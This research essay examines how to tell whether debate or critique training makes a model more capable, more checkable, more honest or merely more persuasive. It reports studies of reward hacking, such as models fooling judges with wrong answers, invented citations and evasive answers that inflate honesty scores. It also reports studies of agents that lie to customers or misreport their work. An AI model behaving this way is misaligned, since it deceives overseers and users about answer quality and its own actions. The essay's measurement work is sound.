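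Some parts of a research plan are checkable too. A proposal to test whether a sleep course reduces sick leave among nurses might cite an earlier trial, assume that 80% of the nurses will finish the course, and predict that sick leave will fall within six months. A reader can look up the trial, compare the 80% with similar courses, and wait for the sick-leave figures. These checks wouldn't show whether the question is worth the money. Training could still make a model state more of its case as claims that readers can check, and researchers could measure whether readers then catch more of its mistakes. The existing studies of long reports and research papers test ways to check the text or count its faults, but they don't train a model to be easier to check.

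Rewarding outputs for looking easy to check could do harm. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared models at successive stages of training and found that the rate of invented citations rose from 4.78% in the base model to 56.66% at the final stage. Asking for sources increased this rate much more in the later models than in the base models, yet a crude score for how well sourced a text looked would have favoured the later models. The study didn't vary the reward, so it can't show that the reward caused the increase. The result is still a good reason not to reward a citation until somebody has looked it up.

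Checking a number against its source can also be difficult. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined 135 papers written by nine AI research agents. Most of the unsupported numbers were real values from the agents' own files, but the papers attached them to the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files accepted almost all of them. A stricter program tried to trace each number to the result it was supposed to describe. It was usually right when it certified a claim, but most of the claims it couldn't certify were also traceable.

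If the stricter program were used as a training reward, it would mostly err by giving no credit for true claims, which could teach a model to write only sentences the program can trace. In the *RLAC* biography experiment, the model trained against a frozen critic similarly became more accurate partly by saying less.

Some claims can't be traced to a source. The benchmark *DEER* (2025) sorts the claims in expert reports into six types and checks three of them against evidence: claims with a citation, and two types of uncited claim whose support appears elsewhere in the report. It leaves out structural, internal and otherwise unverifiable claims. The share of checkable claims would be easy to report for a research plan, but a model could raise it by adding trivial facts.

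*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a record that would be harder to inflate. The researcher fixes the exact wording of each claim before any checking begins, then notes whether it rests on a formal proof, a computation or no check. This helps because a check can confirm something narrower than the claim. A program might confirm that sick leave fell by 8% after the sleep course, while the paper states that the course caused the fall.

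A reader might check a random sample of the assumptions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such small checks justify accepting a model's claim. In its example, the organiser of a conference has a schedule that is supposed to have no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as one speaker's free hours, compares it with the records, and rejects the schedule if any check fails.

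Suppose there are 40 requirements and the schedule breaks ten of them. Each check then has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong, and the chance that 11 checks all find nothing is

$$0.75^{11}\approx 4\%$$

If the schedule breaks only one requirement, 11 checks will miss it about 76% of the time. More checks would help, but each one also gives the organiser another chance to make a mistake. If an organiser wrongly marks a satisfied requirement as broken 2% of the time, a perfect schedule passes all 11 checks with probability $0.98^{11}$, or about 80%.

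A research plan is harder to check than a schedule because nobody has a complete list of its requirements. The model could list 40 true assumptions and leave out the one that will ruin the study. People also find it hard to judge steps in isolation. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' simulations used language models instead of people, so the results don't show how well a person would do.

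People can eventually compare a prediction with what happened. *RLHS* (2025) tested a version of this idea with an assistant that advised shoppers. One model learned from ratings given straight after the advice, and another from ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. In a study with 200 people, the second model was more truthful and left fewer buyers with regrets, although the first had slightly higher initial ratings. A shopper soon finds out whether a product has the promised feature, but a research plan may take years to produce a result. To simulate that result, a model would have to guess whether the plan works, which is the judgement the reward was supposed to supply.

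## How can a gain in capability be told from one in honesty, checkability or persuasion?

When training raises a judge's approval, the model may have improved in one of several ways, or not at all. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge approves 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. After training, the approval rate is 67.5%. The invented figures below show three changes that would each produce this increase.

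| What changed | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approval | Correct verdicts | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% | 76% | 0.50 |
| Capability | 75% | 80% | 30% | 67.5% | 77.5% | 0.46 |
| Persuasion | 60% | 80% | 48.75% | 67.5% | 68.5% | 0.33 |
| Checkability | 60% | 97.5% | 22.5% | 67.5% | 89.5% | 0.78 |

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right, $T$ the share of right answers that the judge approves and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it approves. Total approval is then $A=aT+(1-a)F$. A developer who knows these numbers at two points in training can split the change in approval exactly:

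$$\Delta A=\Delta a\,(\bar T-\bar F)+\bar a\,\Delta T+(1-\bar a)\,\Delta F$$

Here $\Delta$ means the change, and a bar means the average of the two values. The $\Delta a$ term is the part of the rise that comes from better answers, and the $\Delta F$ term is the part that comes from the judge approving wrong answers more often. In the checkability row, approving more right answers adds 10.5 points and approving fewer wrong ones subtracts 3.

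Honesty doesn't appear in the table, because measuring it requires some evidence of what the model believed.

### Measures that need an answer key

*Standalone accuracy*, $a$, is the proposer's accuracy when it works alone on new questions. It is the most direct measure of capability, but a right answer can follow from bad reasoning, so someone has to read a sample of the solutions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for the hardest problems their models solved. Of the 25 such problems that an untrained model solved in grade-school mathematics, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. For a trained model on a harder competition, only 4 of 6 did.

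Accuracy can also rise because a model learns to finish its answers within the length limit. If a model finishes 75% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, its accuracy is 60%. If training raises the share it finishes to 93.75% and it still gets 80% of those right, its accuracy rises to 75%, although it reasons no better. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 models trained with answer keys with the models they started from. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the starting models often ran out of tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in scores. On problems where training had helped under the 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

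The Qwen debate experiment limited the proposer's reasoning to 768 tokens, so accuracy may have risen partly because the proposer learned to finish within the limit. Researchers can check this by testing the trained and untrained models at a much higher limit, or by comparing them only on problems that both finish.

The *false approval rate*, $F$, is the main measure of persuasion, but it must be read alongside $T$, because a judge that rejects everything never approves a wrong answer. $F$ can also rise without any answer becoming more persuasive. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers, half crude and half subtle. The judge approves 10% of the crude ones and 50% of the subtle ones, so $F$ is 30%. If training fixes 15 of the crude ones, $F$ rises to 42%, because most of the remaining wrong answers are subtle. Comparing only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training,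 as Wen and colleagues did, corrects for this.

Kenton and colleagues tracked reward hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines $T$ and $F$ in one number:

$$\text{MCC}=(T-F)\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{A(1-A)}}$$

The square root makes MCC depend on accuracy as well. In the capability row of the table, the judge treats right and wrong answers exactly as before, but MCC falls from 0.50 to 0.46. A slight fall in MCC while accuracy is rising is therefore not evidence of hacking.

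People working under a time limit can also give the verdicts, which measures checkability directly. Each person should see answers from several versions of the model in random order, without knowing which version wrote them, and should never see the same question twice. Separate figures for $T$ and $F$ then show whether people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kim and Lee's translator allows a stricter comparison, because it rewrites an answer without changing its conclusion. Both results depend on the time limit, since text that helps someone with 45 seconds may leave out details that someone with an hour would want.

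### New skill, or skill the model already had?

A higher accuracy score doesn't show whether the model learned to solve new problems or just became more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes. To find out, researchers compare the trained model with repeated attempts by the untrained one. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are right, the standard estimate is

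$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem in 2 of 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@50 of about 75%. If training raised its pass@1 on this problem to 75%, the model would have become reliable at something it could already do.

Yue and colleagues found that training with an answer key mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already reach. Their trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Yang likewise found that problems only the trained model had solved in eight tries, minus those only the starting model had solved, added at most 2.1 points to any average score. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained models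 had solved, only 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

There are exceptions. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that, on an artificial task with known rewriting rules, the untrained model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved some within 16. Training had combined simple steps the model already knew into longer procedures. *KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search for information did better in two attempts than its starting model did in 16. That is weaker evidence of new skill, since the untrained models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed more than 16 attempts to catch up.

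*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its simulated world, training produced a new behaviour only if enough groups of attempts were likely to contain at least one success. Below that threshold, training strengthened existing behaviours. A debate could in principle lower the threshold by helping the judge recognise a rare success, but it can't reward an answer that the proposer never writes.

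Making an existing skill reliable is still a gain in capability, because a user usually sees only one answer. Whether training did this or taught a new skill matters for cost and for how far the training could go. If the untrained model already writes the right answer in one attempt out of ten, sampling more answers might replace the training, provided somebody can pick out the right one, which is the hard part on a non-verifiable task. Researchers could ask experts to choose the best of 16 untrained essays and compare it with a single essay from the trained model. If the chosen essay is at least as good, the training probably didn't teach the model to write anything it couldn't write before.

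### When other judges are fooled too

Scoring the answers with a fresh judge, one that played no part in training, doesn't reliably detect persuasion. Two experiments from 2026 show that the fresh judge's approval can rise even when the model has only learned the weaknesses of the judge used in training.

In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, the judge's approval rate rose sharply while accuracy stayed flat. The judge approved roughly 96% of right answers before and after training, so almost all of the rise came from approving more wrong answers, as in the persuasion row of the table. Judges from other developers also approved more wrong answers, with the rate rising from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Of the 255 answers newly approved by all three judges (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), 117 replaced answers that none of them had approved.

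Zhou also shows that the gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed $1-a$, because only wrong answers can be wrongly approved. When the models could write out their reasoning, their accuracy rose to about 84% and the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model usually gets wrong, and without an answer key, developers may not know how often the model is wrong.

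A developer can look for this weakness before training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and kept the one the judge rated highest. Compared with using a single program, this raised the gap between the judge's approval and the hidden test results from 0.20 to 0.59. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

Zhou's remedy, making the judge commit to its own answer first, removed most of the false approvals in mathematics. If the judge works independently, it can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false approval rate can't exceed its own error rate. That also explains why the method fails with weak judges. On the programs, it helped the larger judges, but the gap for the smallest one grew from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Debate is supposed to help judges that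 can't solve the task themselves, and committing first does little for them.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary instructions, including writing tasks. A strong model, gpt-oss-120b, scored sample responses, and smaller Qwen judges learned to predict its scores. The team then used the small judges' verdicts to train other models and had gpt-oss-120b score their responses.

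Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Models trained on the immediate judges got nearly perfect scores from those judges but falling scores from gpt-oss-120b, so the stronger judge's scores revealed the reward hacking. Models trained on the reasoning judges scored well with both. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these high scores came from text that deceived the judges, not from better responses. One model built on Llama 3.1 8B also beat its baseline in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. Rewriting the instructions for gpt-oss-120b didn't solve the problem.

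A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of the results of training. An immediate judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet gpt-oss-120b detected the reward hacking in models trained on the immediate judge and missed it in those trained on the reasoning judge. One possible reason is that the reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and so made the same mistakes. Training on reasoning judges that had not learned to imitate it also produced hacking that gpt-oss-120b could detect.

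A held-out judge is therefore more useful for detecting reward hacking than for proving improvement. If its scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, the model is probably hacking the reward. If both rise, someone still has to read the outputs to tell whether they improved.

### Comparing assertions with beliefs

The usual test of honesty, used in MASK (Ren et al.), compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. MASK counts the unpressured answer as a belief only if the model gives it consistently across three neutral questions and, for yes-or-no facts, two indirect ones. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies.

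A model can raise its honesty score by evading questions, since evasion doesn't count as lying. Suppose a model lies in 40 of 100 cases, tells the truth in 40 and evades the question in 20. Its honesty score is 60%. If training makes it lie in 20 cases, tell the truth in 30 and evade in 50, the score rises to 80%, although the model tells the truth less often. Researchers should report how often the model lies, tells the truth and evades, and also how often it has no consistent belief, because those cases don't count as lies either.

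MASK also excludes matters of opinion and lies by omission, both common in long-form writing. *AgentDecept* (2026) covers omissions by comparing what agents report about their work with a record of what they did. It counts concealment and evasive wording as well as plain falsehoods, and pairs each task that puts the agent under pressure with a similar one that doesn't. Comparing reports with records would also suit a coding agent trained by debate. For example, if the agent claims that all the tests passed, researchers can check the log to see whether it ran them.

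It is hard to know what a model believes after training. A model might learn to repeat a false claim even in answer to a neutral question, and MASK would then record a mistaken belief instead of a lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports a real case in which Qwen3 models often make false statements about politically sensitive events but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge. To guard against this error, researchers can record the model's beliefs before training and also check whether the trained model contradicts them. This can't distinguish a lie from a sincere change of mind, but it shows which cases need a closer look.

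Other tests use slightly different definitions of belief:

- *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) requires five answers that agree with one another and with the truth. This makes it more likely that the model knows the answer, but it leaves out lies about things the model is wrong about.
- *Did you lie?* (2026) accepts one correct answer to a neutral prompt. It also warns that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the character's false belief, in which case repeating it isn't a lie.
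- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) asks science questions on their own, then repeats them with a note from a supposed expert who favours a particular answer. It counts how often the model switches to agree with the expert, so a model that was wrong from the start doesn't count as dishonest.

The choice of honesty test matters. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often nine models gave deliberately faulty help with harmful requests, and found no significant correlation between that rate and their rate of lying on MASK. Nine is a small sample, but one honesty score can't stand for all kinds of dishonesty. The difficulty of the questions may matter too. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu et al., 2026) found that signs of deception increased with difficulty for most of the 16 models tested, even on harmless prompts. An honesty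 test on easy facts could therefore miss a problem that appears on tasks as hard as those used in training.

A later benchmark, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), separates honesty from persuasion by measuring both how often a model lies and how often its lies succeed. The model plays a customer-service agent and first answers a neutral question about what a customer is owed, such as a refund to a card. The test continues only if the answer is correct, and the model then has a private incentive to keep the company's money. A lie usually counts as a success if the customer doesn't detect it and doesn't receive what is owed.

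Training an agent for honesty on the benchmark reduced lying. Training graded on deception didn't produce significantly more lies when the agent had an incentive to lie, but when it had no such incentive, its false claims succeeded more often. Debate training might likewise make a model's lies more convincing without making them more frequent, and the lying rate alone wouldn't reveal this.

For essays and plans, a graded measure may work better than counting lies. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares how strongly a model commits to an answer with the probability it gives that the answer is true. On average, commitment was higher than the stated probability in responses flagged as deceptive and lower in the others. A researcher could similarly ask a model, outside the debate, how likely its plan is to work. If the model estimates 30% but wrote in the plan that success is highly likely,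 the wording is misleading whether or not the plan succeeds.

### Flaws that a model can detect but not explain

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, suggested another comparison. A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to show a person what is wrong with it. They measured three abilities on the same scale:

- *Generating* is the average quality of a single answer.
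- *Discriminating* is the quality of the answer that the model scores higher when it has written two.
- *Criticising* is the quality of the answer with the less serious flaws, when the model has written a critique of each and a person decides which criticisms are valid and how serious they are.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. Choosing between two answers at random gives a right one 60% of the time, and always choosing the better one gives a right one 84% of the time, because both are wrong 16% of the time. If choosing by the model's own scores gives a right answer 76% of the time, and a person choosing with the help of its critiques gets one 70% of the time, the gap between discriminating and criticising is 6 points. This gap means the model has information about the answers' quality that its critiques don't convey to the reader.

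Saunders and colleagues found such a gap when models summarised passages and solved logic puzzles, but not in addition or reading comprehension, where critiques did better than the model's own scores. For summaries, larger models were better critics, but the gap stayed about the same. Part of that gap may have arisen because the model, when scoring, recognised the style of certain writers and guessed that their summaries were usually worse, without spotting flaws.

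Measuring these gaps would help show what critic training achieves. If discriminating improves, the model has become better at recognising good work. If the gap between discriminating and criticising shrinks while discriminating stays the same, the model has become better at explaining what it already recognises. A large gap can be a sign of dishonesty, but it can also mean the model can't put the problem into words, so the measurement needs to be combined with a test of what the model believes.

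### When there is no answer key

The obvious substitute for an answer key is to have experts judge the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model to write research plans. They extracted goals and rubrics from published papers, and a frozen copy of the original model graded each plan against the rubric. Machine-learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of the goals. The plans had a strict length limit because longer plans satisfy more criteria and model judges tend to prefer them.

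A preference of 70% is hard to explain as noise, and the graders were people, whereas a model supplied the reward. But experts can also be persuaded, and they disagreed a great deal about proposals in the TASTE benchmark. Goel and colleagues' experts judged how likely each plan was to lead to a good outcome, but nobody carried the plans out.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested outcomes by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language models, some written by experts and others by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

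| Overall score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ones as proposals but lost that advantage once they were carried out. With so few projects, their lower final score isn't clearly different from the human one, but their larger fall is statistically significant. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated, so the problem isn't limited to AI ideas. The model is old, and newer ones may propose ideas that hold up better. Still, a reward based on how good a plan looks could have favoured the wrong ideas here.

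Outcomes are the best evidence of capability, but they are expensive. At the rates Si and colleagues paid, the work and the reviews would have cost about $120,000, not counting computing. Outcomes also depend on luck and on the person doing the work, so one success is weak evidence that a plan is good. Outcomes are therefore worth collecting for a small sample, mainly to see whether experts' preferences predict them.

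Testing with planted flaws takes less work. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot mistake, then had others look for problems. Readers who saw critiques from a model found the planted mistake 45% of the time, compared with 27% without critiques. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed (71% against 73%), so readers weren't just accepting more complaints.

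Planted mistakes could measure how easy a proposer's writing is to check. An editor could insert the same kinds of mistakes, such as a missing control group or a sample too small for the claimed effect, into plans from the trained and untrained models. If readers find more of the planted mistakes in the trained model's plans, its writing is probably easier to check. But a model's own mistakes may be much harder to find than planted ones, especially after training has removed those its judge could see.

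### A design that could separate the gains

A useful experiment would combine two tasks. In competitive programming, hidden tests provide an answer key. The other task would be to plan small machine-learning experiments that a researcher could run in a day, which would make outcomes affordable. The same starting model would be trained in several ways:

- with the judge's verdict alone;
- with the judge's verdict alone, but with the same learning rate and number of proposer updates as in debate;
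- by debate, with one model playing both roles;
- by debate, with the critic as a separate model;
- by critique and revision;
- by revision without a critique, using the same judge to select the rewrites;
- with the hidden tests as the reward, on the programming task only.

Each version needs at least three runs, since several of the gains reported so far are small enough to be chance differences between runs. The team should choose its settings and when to stop training before looking at any hidden results, so that those choices aren't based on the answer key. The starting model's honesty score should have room to rise or fall. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives MASK scores of about 45% for one open model and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, so the first would be better for detecting an improvement.

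After training, the proposer would work alone, without a debate prompt. The team would measure its accuracy at the training length limit and at a much higher one, and compare it with up to several hundred attempts by the untrained model. People would then check each program for five minutes without knowing which version of the model wrote it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false approvals from 30% to 45%, the team would need about 160 wrong programs from each version. Mixing in the same number of correct programs would bring the checking time to about 27 hours per version. An even mix keeps people from seeming to be better checkers just because one model is right more often.

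The honesty tests would include MASK, with lies and evasions counted separately, and a comparison of the model's reports with its logs. These results would point to each kind of gain:

| Kind of gain | Accuracy working alone | Right answers people approve | Wrong answers people approve, on questions wrong both times | Lies and misreports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Rises | Little change | Little change | Little change |
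| Checkability | Little change | Rises or holds steady | Falls | Little change |
| Honesty | Little change | Little change | Little change | Fall, without more evasion or less accurate beliefs |
| Persuasion | Little change | Rises or holds steady | Rises | May not change |

Real results would probably be mixed. If accuracy and false approvals both rise, the formula for the change in approval gives the contribution of each. If the accuracy gain disappears at the higher length limit, the model has mostly learned to finish within the lower one. If the gain remains, and the trained model still solves more problems than the original model when each has hundreds of attempts, it has probably learned something new.

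Comparing the versions would show where a gain came from. Debate has to beat the judge-only version after the same number of updates, because otherwise its advantage might come from slower training. Critique has to beat revision without a critique, or the judge's selection might account for the improvement. If the model that played both roles lies more than the proposer with a separate critic, the habits it learned as critic have probably carried over to its role as proposer.

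Experts would choose between research plans from each version of the model, readers would look for planted flaws, and researchers would carry out a random sample of perhaps 30 plans from each version. A stronger judge would also score every plan, but its scores would serve only as a warning of possible problems. If experts prefer the plans from the debate-trained model and those plans also lead to better experiments, debate has improved the model's planning. If experts prefer them but the experiments turn out no better, and readers miss more of the planted flaws, the model has mostly learned to make its plans look good.
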